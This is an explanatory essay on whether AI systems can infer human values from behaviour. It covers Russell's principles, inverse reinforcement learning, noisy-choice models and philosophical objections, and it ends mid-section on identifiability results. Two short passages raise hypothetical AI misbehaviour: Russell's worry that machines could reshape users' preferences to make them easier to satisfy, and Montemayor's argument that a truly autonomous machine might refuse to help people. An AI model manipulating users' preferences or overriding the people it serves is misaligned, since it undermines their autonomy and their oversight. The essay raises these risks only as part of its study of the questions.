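# Can AI systems learn human values from behaviour alone?

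## What it means to learn values from behaviour

Value learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which a machine infers what people want from evidence about them. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as the routes people drive, the things they buy, and which of two options they choose. These methods are meant to spare programmers from having to specify in advance what people want, which is difficult because a machine pursues a fixed objective as written and people are bad at writing objectives that leave nothing out. For example, a household robot told to feed the children when the fridge is empty might cook the family's cat if it has data on the cat's nutritional value but not on its sentimental value.

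"Values" here means what a person cares about and would stand by on reflection. Defenders of value learning hold that actions carry information about values because values help produce actions. Critics, including the philosopher Carlos Montemayor, answer that a behavioural record (data on what people did, without their reasons) is only a list of correlated events until someone grasps what was salient to the person acting and what was relevant to their purpose. Something is salient if it stands out to someone, and relevant if it bears on the purpose or the right judgment, whether or not it stands out.

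### Russell's three principles

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out his three principles for AI designers. The first is that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The second is that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are. The third, which matters most here, is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

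Russell uses the word "preferences" broadly. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, and then say which life you would rather have. Whatever would decide that choice counts as a preference, including minor tastes such as whether you like pizza. He deliberately avoids the word "values" because to most readers it suggests moral principles, and he is not proposing to build moral principles into machines.

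Russell's third principle makes two claims. The first is about what "preference" means. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say a preference exists if it would make no difference to any choice a person makes or might make. The second, practical claim is that a machine can become more useful by observing people's choices, because those choices reveal information about their preferences. The first claim is easier to accept because it covers hypothetical choices, including the one between the two films, while a behavioural record contains only the choices somebody actually made. Even if every preference would affect some possible choice, the record could still contain too little to reveal it.

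"Behaviour" is just as broad. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists "choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts, and social structures." Russell's third principle therefore covers much more than inferring values from clicks and footsteps.

### From actions back to a reward function

Most technical work replaces values with something simpler, a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much a person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy, a full description of how an agent acts in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine starts with an expert's demonstrations and infers a reward function that explains them (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement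 Learning*).

Russell came to the idea in 1997, when he and two colleagues were trying to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They got stuck because nobody knew what flies and cockroaches were optimising. While walking downhill to a supermarket over uneven paving, Russell noticed his own gait changing and realised that they already had the behaviour and should be trying to infer the reward from it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early paper he wrote with Andrew Ng, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, which is a strong assumption about insects and even more so about people.

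Learning the reward function is more useful than copying the policy, because a copied policy breaks when circumstances change. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." Russell's favourite demonstration is Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters. Expert pilots can make them loop and spiral, but replaying a pilot's control movements works badly because the conditions never repeat exactly. Abbeel's algorithm estimated the path the pilot was aiming for and flew it better than the pilot, who reacted more slowly and kept making small mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works for tasks like this one, where the demonstrator is skilled and the aim is fairly clear.

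A system can infer values from behaviour by revising probabilities. In Russell's example, a robot tries to infer whether a traveller, Harriet, prefers aisle seats to window seats. It starts by assigning a probability to each reward function she might have. The airline then gives Harriet a window seat, and she accepts it without opening the seat map. If she cared much about getting an aisle seat, she would probably have looked, so the robot shifts probability towards reward functions on which she is indifferent or prefers the window. This inference depends on two assumptions that Russell states: Harriet probably noticed it was a window seat, and she probably wasn't in a hurry. Without them, her acceptance would be very weak evidence of her preference.

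Basic IRL also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Russell and his colleagues dropped that assumption in what they call assistance games, where a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't are both trying to serve it. In one such game, Harriet values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55 cents. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and afterwards the robot will make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With the robot watching, making two staples would lead it to make 90 staples, worth $49.50, while making one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth $50. So she makes one of each. An observer who assumed she was working alone would wrongly conclude that she valued the two items equally.

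### The human model and the noisy-choice rule

Any inference from behaviour to values needs a human model, which is the learning system's assumption about how a person's values, beliefs and errors produce behaviour. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a bad move and loses, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well infer that the player wanted to lose.

The standard way to allow for error is the noisy-choice rule, often called Boltzmann rationality, which economists and psychologists also use. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general account of reward learning on it. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and an observer learns nothing from it. As β grows very large, the person always picks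 the best option, so whatever they pick must be worth at least as much to them as everything they passed over. The paper justifies the formula on the grounds that it assumes as little as possible about a person beyond their settling, on average, for a result within a fixed margin of the best.

Take a person who chooses between tea and coffee on ten mornings and has tea on eight of them. With two options the rule becomes

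P(tea) = exp(β × R(tea)) / [exp(β × R(tea)) + exp(β × R(coffee))]

where R is the reward of each drink. Dividing the probability of tea by the probability of coffee cancels the denominator and leaves exp(β × gap), where the gap is R(tea) − R(coffee). The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4. So β × gap = ln 4, and if β is 1, the reward gap is about 1.39 in favour of tea.

Ten mornings is a small sample. A drinker with no preference would have about a 5 per cent chance of choosing tea on at least eight of them, so a careful system would consider a range of gaps around 1.39. More mornings would narrow that range, but they would not determine β. The same choices imply a gap of 0.69 if β is 2 and 2.77 if β is a half. They fix only the product of β and the gap, so separating how much the person cares from how reliably she acts on it requires other information. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer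 the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that favouring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem.

We also have to assume which options were available. Suppose the coffee machine was broken on five of the ten mornings, and the record doesn't show it. Then the person had a choice on only five mornings and chose tea on three of them, so the gap at β = 1 falls from 1.39 to ln 1.5, about 0.41, for the same record of drinks.

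What a system learns also depends on its features, the properties of a situation that it can represent, because it can assign value only to these. If its features are "tea" and "coffee", it will infer that a person likes tea, even if the person goes to the kettle because a friend stands there at eleven. Quanta Magazine describes a mild form of this problem in Gemini, a robot used by Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. When a person setting a table puts a fork to the left of a plate, the robot cannot tell from that one demonstration whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot of the table. A few more demonstrations resolve the ambiguity, provided that the robot can represent "left of the plate".

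### What counts as behaviour

Whether behaviour is enough to learn someone's values depends heavily on which kinds of behaviour count as evidence. Data on some kinds of behaviour include more about the person's situation than data on others.

Routes, purchases and other plain choices are the weakest behavioural evidence of a person's values, because the observer sees what the person did but has to guess what else she could have done. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice of one path over every other path the person might have taken. This makes a single demonstration very informative, since it compares the chosen path with so many alternatives, but also risky, since nobody observed those alternatives and the assumed set can be wrong.

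Asking a person to compare two options removes the need to guess which options they were considering. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. Someone shows the person two paths and asks which is better. If both paths end at the goal and only one crosses the rug, the answer can show that the person doesn't want the robot to cross the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of a path around the rug to the goal gives evidence about both. A comparison therefore gives clearer evidence about fewer preferences, and only about differences the questioner thought to include.

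An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" states part of what the person wants. But a sentence has no reward of its own in these models, so somebody has to supply a mapping from sentences to the robot paths that would satisfy them. Jeon and colleagues also use a mapping for the off switch, treating a press as a choice of "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do.

Speech and writing are by far the richest kind of behavioural evidence. Russell includes books, films and broadcasts, and even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley. He also includes the physical world: a visitor who found the Earth's houses empty could learn something from the vases standing in the middle of tables rather than at the edge. He doesn't expect a machine to believe everything in the human record, which includes propaganda and fiction. A sensible reader treats a statement as something a person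 chose to say, perhaps in order to mislead. Still, people give their reasons in text, which no log of routes or clicks records. "I took the stairs because lifts frighten me" shows what was salient to the speaker. A system that learns from text, as language models do, is therefore learning from behaviour in Russell's sense but not in the narrow one. A critic thinking of clicks and a defender thinking of books can disagree about whether behaviour is enough without contradicting each other.

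### How much interpretation a machine would need

All sides accept that behavioural data need some interpretation, but they disagree about how much, and about whether a machine can provide it. Interpreting the data requires an interpretive grasp, the ability to tell what was salient and relevant to someone. This requirement comes in three strengths.

The weakest requirement is that designers build in assumptions. An engineer decides what the features are, which options the person had and how people tend to err, and the machine does the arithmetic. The tea calculation relies only on assumptions of this kind. These assumptions can be elaborate. Russell thinks a machine would probably have to know a good deal about how people nest small tasks inside large ones, since someone typing a word is also writing an introduction, which is part of an essay. But the engineer still supplies the understanding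 of people, which is only as good as the engineer's guesses about situations nobody has met yet.

A stronger demand is that the machine share people's concepts, so that it can sort situations into "rude", "dangerous" or "a favour" roughly as a person would, including situations its designers never listed. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the stated assumption that machines could learn such concepts from data. They reasoned that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning had already handled concepts nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog. They acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

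The strongest demand is that the machine have its own attention and needs. On this view, only the sort of thing that gets thirsty or tired can see why tea mattered at eleven o'clock, because parts of a situation stand out to it when it has something at stake. Better data or a better model of humans would not meet this demand. The demand also conflicts with Russell's design, which leaves out such needs for safety. Under his first principle, a machine gives no intrinsic weight to its own well-being or survival, because any such weight might give it an incentive to act against people's interests. A robot that observes Russell's mornings should learn that he wants coffee without coming to want it too.

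### What people value and which values to serve

Even if a machine knew everyone's values perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which of those values it should act on. This is often confused with the question of whether a machine can learn values at all. Leike and colleagues call it the question of the "preference payload" and set it aside, arguing that their method would work whatever the answer. Russell wants a separate model for each person rather than one ideal set of values, and would start by weighing everyone equally, though he grants that this needs many qualifications.

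Russell's example of a corrupt official shows how the two questions differ. The official takes bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children's university. Russell argues that a machine observing him need not learn to take bribes. It should learn that he badly wants his children educated, and look for ways to help that don't harm others. The machine infers the motive behind the bribe, but it doesn't learn the condition about not harming others from watching the official. That condition comes from the first principle, which covers everybody's preferences. Russell concedes that people who actively want others to suffer may need different treatment. The machine's inferences about their preferences could still be entirely accurate.

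Even one person's preferences change with experience, and in *If We Succeed* Russell asks which version of a person a machine should help: the one in 2022, the one in 2035, or some average over time. He also worries that machines could gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Such a machine might predict its users' choices very well because it helped to produce them.

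## Philosophical arguments that behaviour must be interpreted

A sensor on a staircase records the same event whether the person climbing wants exercise, fears the lift or is putting off a meeting. Philosophers have used cases like this in several arguments that a record of behaviour reveals little about someone's values on its own. They disagree about what must be added. Some think a few assumptions that an engineer could write down would be enough, while others, at the opposite extreme, think that only a creature with needs can interpret the behaviour.

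### Montemayor's argument from attention

The most demanding argument starts from attention, which Montemayor (2023), in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, defines as the capacity to identify salient information while inhibiting irrelevant information. He means attention as psychologists study it, which he thinks is very different from the machine-learning technique of the same name. His example is a person choosing fruit. She checks the colour, then notices that one piece is glossier, while keeping track of the time, the shopping list and what she is cooking tonight. She never considers most of what is in the shop. To do this, she has to be sensitive to what matters and insensitive to everything else, and know when to start and stop looking.

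What matters to a person depends on what she needs. Montemayor lists four basic kinds of need: to represent one's surroundings accurately, to keep one's body healthy, to respond to one's emotions, and to be able to give other people reasons for what one does. On his account, attention exists to serve such needs. An agent without any needs would have no basis for finding glossy fruit more important than floor tiles.

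Montemayor also thinks attention explains how people come to share values. When two people are walking in a park and one points at a squirrel, their judgements agree because there is a squirrel and both are attending to it. To talk about it, each must also understand why the other is looking. Biologists may want to identify the species, while old friends may just find the animal funny. He thinks values come to agree in a similar way. People with similar needs attend to the same worthwhile things, such as a friendship, and organise smaller desires around them, such as the desire to keep a conversation lively.

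He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can point at the value of a friendship as they can at a squirrel. He draws on the philosopher Graham Oddie's view that values are real properties that cause people to act, but does not fully endorse it. He insists only that something must fill the squirrel's role, since otherwise there would be nothing for people's desires to agree about.

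He concludes from this that behavioural data alone cannot be enough. Patterns of behaviour supply "at best statistically correlated databases", and someone still has to work out what is salient and relevant about an act of praying, dancing or shopping. Two people can behave identically while one acts from anger and the other from faith. He says current AI cannot do this interpreting because it has none of the needs that make things salient.

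This argument rests on two claims: that records mean nothing definite until someone judges what was relevant, and that only a being with needs of its own can make that judgement. One can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### Equal performance and different motives

Even if a machine interpreted people as accurately as other people do, Montemayor would still want to know how it did so. He distinguishes two possibilities. Extensionally equivalent intelligence matches or beats human performance without sharing the motives behind it. Intensionally equivalent intelligence would do the same tasks because it was motivated to attend to things that met its own needs. The terms come from logic, where two descriptions have the same extension if they pick out the same things, even if they differ in meaning. For example, "the baker" and "the mayor" have the same extension in a village whose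 only baker is also the mayor.

The two kinds of system could have exactly the same success rate, but Montemayor says that only the kind that merely matches performance needs an outside agent to interpret what it does. He suggested in 2023 that all existing AI was of this kind at best. One of his illustrations is a Google search for when the first bridge was built, which returned the first iron bridge, from 1779. Such mistakes are weak evidence about later systems, but his conclusion is meant to apply even to a system that makes none.

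How much the distinction matters for learning values depends on how far the match in performance extends. A machine that matches people only in tested situations may fail badly in a new one, which is a real danger, but one that engineers already know as a failure to generalise. If the machine matches people in every possible situation, it makes no mistakes about anyone's values, and it is hard to see what an outside interpreter would correct. On Montemayor's account, such a machine would still lack responsibility, because an agent can answer for its success only when the success comes from its own motives and skills. Whether a machine can be held responsible is important, but it is a separate question from whether the machine knows what people value.

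His Everest example, taken from Russell, illustrates the failure to generalise. Someone's great ambition is to stand on the summit of Everest. A machine that has learned this goal flies her there by helicopter, and she is deeply dissatisfied because she wanted to climb it. On every mountain in her past, she reached the summit by climbing, so a record of where she has been doesn't show which of the two she cared about. The machine has missed how much people value doing things for themselves. But it could have avoided the error without having an ambition of its own, by asking her or by observing that she once climbed a mountain on foot when she could have taken a cable car.

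### How far the argument reaches Russell

Montemayor presents Russell as proposing that preferences are best understood as patterns of behaviour, but Russell's notion of preferences includes hypothetical choices, and he treats behaviour only as evidence of preferences. Montemayor approvingly quotes Russell's point that a machine must grasp how people nest small tasks inside large ones, and he describes these nested routines as routines of attention. The two largely agree about what a machine would have to understand, but disagree about whether it could learn this by observing people from the outside.

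Montemayor has a better objection, which concerns how behaviour is recorded. Somebody has to sort behaviours into types of action before they can be evidence of preferences, and he argues that this requires a rich understanding of the surroundings. If a camera films a woman kneeling on a floor, whoever labels the film decides whether the database entry reads "praying", "doing yoga" or "looking for an earring". The most important interpretation may therefore happen before a learning algorithm receives the entry.

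Russell could accept this point, since the labels might come from engineers or from a classifier trained on other people's labels. But engineers can't write a rule in advance for every kneeling person, so built-in assumptions cover only some cases, and the labeller has to share people's concepts to interpret the rest. Montemayor's objection doesn't show that the labeller must also have faith to recognise prayer, or have lost an earring to recognise someone looking for one.

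### The frame problem

Montemayor connects attention with the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts matter without checking them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* traces it to a narrower, technical problem in a 1969 paper by the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were using formal logic to describe the effects of actions. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged.

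The obvious solution, adding rules that state what each action doesn't change, would require almost 100,000 rules for 100 actions and 1,000 properties, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. Researchers instead wanted a single default rule that everything stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express a default with open-ended exceptions, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new facts can remove conclusions, and they have more or less solved the technical problem.

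Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem, which remains open. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, but the teapot hasn't and the room is no warmer. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot could save effort by reconsidering only what is relevant, but that depends on its job. The relevant change might be that the cup can now be filled, if the robot is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now exposed, if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could add rules for recognising the job, but those rules would have to pick out relevant features of the situation, and that choice would depend on a wider context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

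An observer who wants to infer values from someone else's actions has the same trouble that the robot in this example has with its own. When a man takes a cup out of a cupboard, he may want the cup, or he may want to clear the shelf. The record "removed cup, 11:02" is consistent with both, so an observer may wrongly conclude that he values empty shelves when he wanted the cup.

One reply is that people don't solve the problem perfectly either. They often overlook consequences, so a machine could use rough shortcuts and still do no worse than a person. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that every shortcut ignores some information, and that deciding what to ignore is the original problem. He is right that the reply doesn't explain how anyone judges relevance, but an engineer doesn't need that explanation if the machine's judgements turn out well. Much of the philosophical case for the problem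 also concerns systems that store their knowledge as sentences and reason over them, though some philosophers argue that neural networks face it too.

The frame problem shows the limits of built-in assumptions. Older, logic-based AI succeeded at chess and in miniature worlds where designers could list beforehand everything that might matter. People cope with an open-ended and changing set of situations, and a machine that interprets them would have to do the same. It would need to share people's concepts to recognise a case of cleaning that no designer had described. The frame problem doesn't show that it would need anything more. Animals may use their needs to settle what is relevant, but to show that a machine must have needs too, the argument would have to rule out every other way of settling it.

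### When the options leave out what mattered

Relevance also affects what counts as an option. Consider a passenger who likes to sit but won't take the last seat on a bus when somebody else might need it. She stands when there is one empty seat, and sits the next day when there are several. If the record lists her options as "sit" and "stand", her choices seem contradictory, because no reward function over those two options can make standing better on one day and sitting better on the next. The noisy-choice rule would treat one of the choices as an error. One choice of each gives odds of 1 to 1, and so a reward gap of zero, which suggests that she doesn't care whether she sits, even though she may care a good deal and her choices are consistent.

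A defender of value learning can reply that the options were badly described. If "take the last seat" and "take one of several seats" count as different options, the contradiction disappears and an ordinary reward function fits both choices. This is correct, but somebody has to know that the number of empty seats was the relevant difference between the two days. If the driver also wore a different tie each day, describing the options by the tie would remove the contradiction equally well.

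The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Fodor's extreme example of a bad description. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on, so every particle in the universe stops being one when he switches the fridge off. Such a property is logically possible, but nobody would want a machine to learn that the passenger likes to sit among fridgeons.

More data would soon rule out explanations involving fridges and ties. It would take longer to find out whether the passenger left the last empty seat out of courtesy or because she dislikes sitting next to strangers, since that seat usually has someone beside it. An observer could separate these explanations by watching what she does when the last empty seat has no seat next to it, but only after thinking of both. Once someone has understood the bus case, an engineer can correct the machine's handling of it by hand. The machine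 would need a concept of courtesy to get such cases right before anyone has listed them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about revealed preferences, the preferences that economists infer from people's choices. Citing the economist Amartya Sen among others, he says it may be impossible to infer them reliably without controversial assumptions about human rationality. He adds that people reveal preferences only about situations they encounter. Emergencies are rare, so there is little evidence of people's preferences in them, though those preferences may matter a great deal.

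### Beliefs and desires fit behaviour only as a pair

Even a complete and well-described list of a person's options does not show what she thought she was choosing. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action makes sense in light of a "primary reason", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains as a belief paired with a desire. For example, a man reaches for the salt because he wants saltier soup and believes the white stuff is salt. If an observer assumes he believes something else, she has to assume he wants something else to explain the same movement.

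*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna.

Watching more purchases might not reveal what Ben values. Suppose he is choosing between two unopened cans, A and B. On one interpretation, he values anchovies at 10 and tuna at 0, and is sure that A holds anchovies and B holds tuna. On the other, he values tuna at 10 and anchovies at 0, and is sure that A holds tuna and B holds anchovies. Either way, A is worth 10 to him and B is worth 0, so he takes A. Swapping his desires and beliefs together leaves every prediction about the unopened cans unchanged. Computer scientists have since proved more general results of this kind.

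Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl, which is far more evidence than any behavioural record contains. He asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He is asking what makes an interpretation of Karl correct, not proposing a method for finding out about real people. His answer relies on constraints that the interpreter brings to the facts. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. Another, a principle of charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would in his place, given a shared way of learning from experience and shared basic values.

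The rationality constraint does little by itself to show what Ben wanted, since both interpretations make him perfectly rational. Charity helps more, because we assume that Ben can read a label, as we can, and conclude that he probably wanted anchovies. People make that assumption without noticing, but a machine has no sense of what it would want in his place unless somebody builds one in or it learns one from data about people.

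De Font-Reaulx describes a way to build interpretation into an AI system, known as Bayesian theory of mind. The system starts with probabilities for what a person wants and believes, and revises both when the person acts. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies and the system already has good evidence that he hates them, it will conclude that he probably picked up the wrong can. The system also had to interpret that earlier evidence.

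This argument is less of an obstacle to value learning than it first appears. Lewis wanted to explain how physical facts, given the right constraints, determine mental ones. If he succeeded, there are facts about Karl's values to discover. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a less hopeful view, on which there is never one uniquely correct way of determining what a person means and believes. Even this indeterminacy might be harmless in practice, if all the remaining interpretations would lead an AI to give the same help. The argument as a whole shows that the interpreter needs built-in assumptions. Charity also requires the interpreter to know what people generally want, but knowing this is different from wanting the same things.

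### Valuing one thing because of another

An observer that knows exactly what a person believes can still mistake a means for an end. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who gets a flu shot and values it only because it makes flu less likely. He argues that the usual mathematics of value learning cannot represent valuing one thing as a means to another.

He objects that utility functions only rank outcomes, or at most measure how much better one is than another. A utility function can represent that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccination because she values being free of flu.

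He has a separate complaint about reward functions. In reinforcement learning, reward is the basic value from which an agent calculates what everything else is worth. If an IRL system assigns a reward to being vaccinated because Miriam chose the shot, it treats a result of her calculation as an input.

He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome, V(o), as follows:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

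Here r(o) is the value o has in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value the person gets from x, according to her own beliefs. Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −100 units, and puts her chance of catching it at 30 per cent without the shot and 10 per cent with it. The shot reduces her expected loss from 30 units to 10, so it is worth 20 units to her, although its value in itself is zero. If she then learned that she was immune, the shot would make no difference to her chances and be worth nothing to her. A system that had stored a basic reward of 20 units for being vaccinated would still offer her injections. It would also have no basis for predicting that she'd like to sit further from a coughing colleague.

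The same structure would let a machine infer values that nobody has ever displayed. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten things the cousin presumably cares about, such as health. He thinks statistics alone would not support such inferences. Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy because it has data on many other listeners, but there are no such data about a catastrophe that has never happened.

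His objection applies only to some uses of reward functions. Suppose an IRL system can represent catching flu as a separate state and includes a model of how Miriam thinks vaccination affects her chances of catching it. It could then assign the reward to staying well and derive the value of the shot from that, without concluding that she values the shot itself. De Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning has the basic tools for this, since some systems use models to predict the consequences of actions. So the vaccination example is an argument for better features and a better human model, which engineers can supply as built-in assumptions.

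In the scorpion example, the machine also needs a concept of danger close enough to ours to include a scorpion, because nobody can list every object that might threaten a person's health. De Font-Reaulx proposes a framework for such inferences but doesn't test it on people. His claim that it would work for unprecedented catastrophes is still a prediction.

### Whether successful prediction is enough

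A defender of value learning might answer all of these arguments by saying that interpretation has no purpose beyond prediction. On this view, a set of beliefs and values that predicts everything Miriam does cannot be wrong about her. A machine would also not need the shared motives that Montemayor demands, because if it predicted people perfectly, it would have interpreted them perfectly.

Whether the answer works depends on which predictions count. Both interpretations of Ben predict his purchases equally well, but they predict different facial expressions when he opens the can and imply different advice for anyone making him a sandwich. Miriam's two interpreters agree about this year's flu shot but disagree about what she would do if she were immune. Predicting only recorded choices is therefore too low a standard, and a much better one is predicting every choice a person might face. This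 is close to Russell's view that a preference must make a difference to some choice, actual or possible.

A record of behaviour contains only the choices people actually made. To predict their choices in new situations, a system has to treat some features of the old situations as the ones that mattered. Prediction may well be the right test of an interpretation, but it doesn't provide a way to produce one. It is also an unreliable test when the system can change the people whose choices it predicts, a possibility that worries Russell.

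### Understanding salience without sharing needs

The most damaging reply to Montemayor is that a machine could model what is salient to people without anything being salient to it. His own discussion of empathy supports this reply. He distinguishes emotional empathy, feeling something of what another person feels, from cognitive empathy, recognising that person's state by representing their situation and classifying the salient features of their expressions. People with psychopathy, he says, are very good at cognitive empathy but completely lack the remorse that goes with emotional empathy. They can therefore tell what a frightened person cares about without caring about it themselves.

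The example of people with psychopathy shows that an interpreter can understand a concern without sharing it. It doesn't prove that an interpreter could manage with no needs at all, because people with psychopathy do have other needs. But Montemayor would have to explain why having needs of some other kind makes the understanding possible. He observes that humans and animals are the only intelligent beings we know of, and that all of them use attention to satisfy their needs. This is good evidence about how evolution produced interpreters, but weaker evidence that an interpreter couldn't work in some other way.

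Having human needs helps an observer interpret human behaviour. Russell notes that people understand one another partly by using their own minds as a model, and that machines can't simulate a person so easily. An observer who has been thirsty needs little data to see why someone crossed the road to a drinking fountain. A machine would have to learn the connection from many examples, or from what people have written about thirst. This gives people a large advantage, especially in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that a machine could never interpret behaviour as well as they do.

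De Font-Reaulx's model suggests how a machine might do this, since it infers why Miriam wants the shot without having any desire to avoid flu itself. He doesn't discuss salience, but a similar system could estimate what a person noticed along with her beliefs and desires. Psychologists have tested experimentally whether human observers reason in roughly this way. The frame problem would still apply, because the system would need to represent what there was to notice, so the reply doesn't remove the need for shared concepts.

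Montemayor thinks that the attention required for knowledge and reasoning could in principle be built into AI. He treats moral understanding differently because he ties it to feelings, and feelings to living bodies. Yet he allows that a machine that only simulated emotional intelligence might approximate it safely enough to count as morally trustworthy, though it would never be entirely safe. If so, a machine could serve people's values reasonably well without having moral understanding in his sense.

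Meeting that demand would also be dangerous. Montemayor argues that any genuinely intelligent machine would be autonomous, with goals of its own, and so could not be subservient to human preferences in the way Russell wants. If he is right, a machine that met his standard for understanding people would have its own reasons for refusing to help them. If a machine without needs could interpret people well, its designer would be wise not to give it any.

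### Knowing people's values and deciding which to adopt

De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it has a negligible effect on his health. Even if a machine correctly inferred what he wants, why he wants it, and what he would want if he knew more, a better theory of his psychology would not determine whether the machine should help him smoke.

Gabriel argues from the distinction between facts and values that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do, or even what they believe they ought to do, because people could be mistaken about both. Learning from examples doesn't avoid this problem. Nobody has to write down a moral principle, but somebody still has to choose the examples. That means deciding who counts as a moral expert or, if the machine is to learn from everyone, whether to include people whose conduct is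 plainly unethical.

Gabriel gives three reasons why a machine shouldn't simply satisfy the preferences people reveal. People sometimes want things that harm them, for example because of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others conduct their private lives, and satisfying those could restrict others' freedom. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. He quotes Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone better off. Such a person may ask for less than she is entitled to.

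A person with ordinary human attention and needs can't infer what ought to be done from what people want, and neither could a machine that had them. This claim is separate from the others because it would remain true if every problem of interpretation were solved, so it doesn't call for any degree of interpretive ability.

Defenders of value learning can accept all this, and Leike and colleagues already treat it as a separate question. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Montemayor uses the term "Authority Problem" for the question of who decides, and would start from human rights.

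The two questions overlap in one case, if a person's values are what she would stand by on reflection. A machine then has to judge which of her choices were mistakes, and it can't learn what counts as a mistake from observation alone. Suppose a woman has learned from years of poverty to expect little, and she turns down a free training course. A good interpreter might discover that she never imagined such a course was meant for people like her. It would still need a normative assumption to decide whether her modest hopes are part of her values or an effect of poverty. Gabriel makes the same point about informed preferences, the ones people would have if they were rational and well informed. To find them, a machine has to correct the preferences it observes, so its method is no longer strictly empirical.

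## Mathematical results on what behaviour can reveal

Computer scientists have proved several theorems about how much behaviour can reveal about the reward function behind it. Most of these theorems assume that the observer has far more evidence than any real record contains, often the person's complete policy, so gathering more data would not remove the limits they establish. The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the person's rationality, and the observer can infer less when those assumptions are weaker.

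### Rewards that fit an optimal agent

The mildest result is in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the agent is optimal, meaning that in every situation it takes the action that brings the most reward in the long run, and they work out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including some that The Gradient rightly calls silly. One of these gives every state a reward of zero. Every action is then equally good, so this reward function fits every possible policy.

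Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition. A reward function fits if, in every state, the observed action does at least as well as taking some other action once and then returning to the observed policy:

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward of each state. Pπ and Pa list the chances of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition because it makes the left side zero. Averaging any two rewards that satisfy the condition gives another that does, so the solutions form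 a continuous region. Watching the same policy in the same surroundings for longer never shrinks this region.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well. But the researchers chose this rule themselves, and an agent's behaviour does not show that its true reward is the one with the widest margin.

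### Removing ambiguity with new situations

Amin and Singh argue that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in any environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because the second list only shifts and rescales the first. They call this representational unidentifiability, and they include in it a reward of zero in every state, which no experiment can rule out. The remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises because the observer has seen too few situations.

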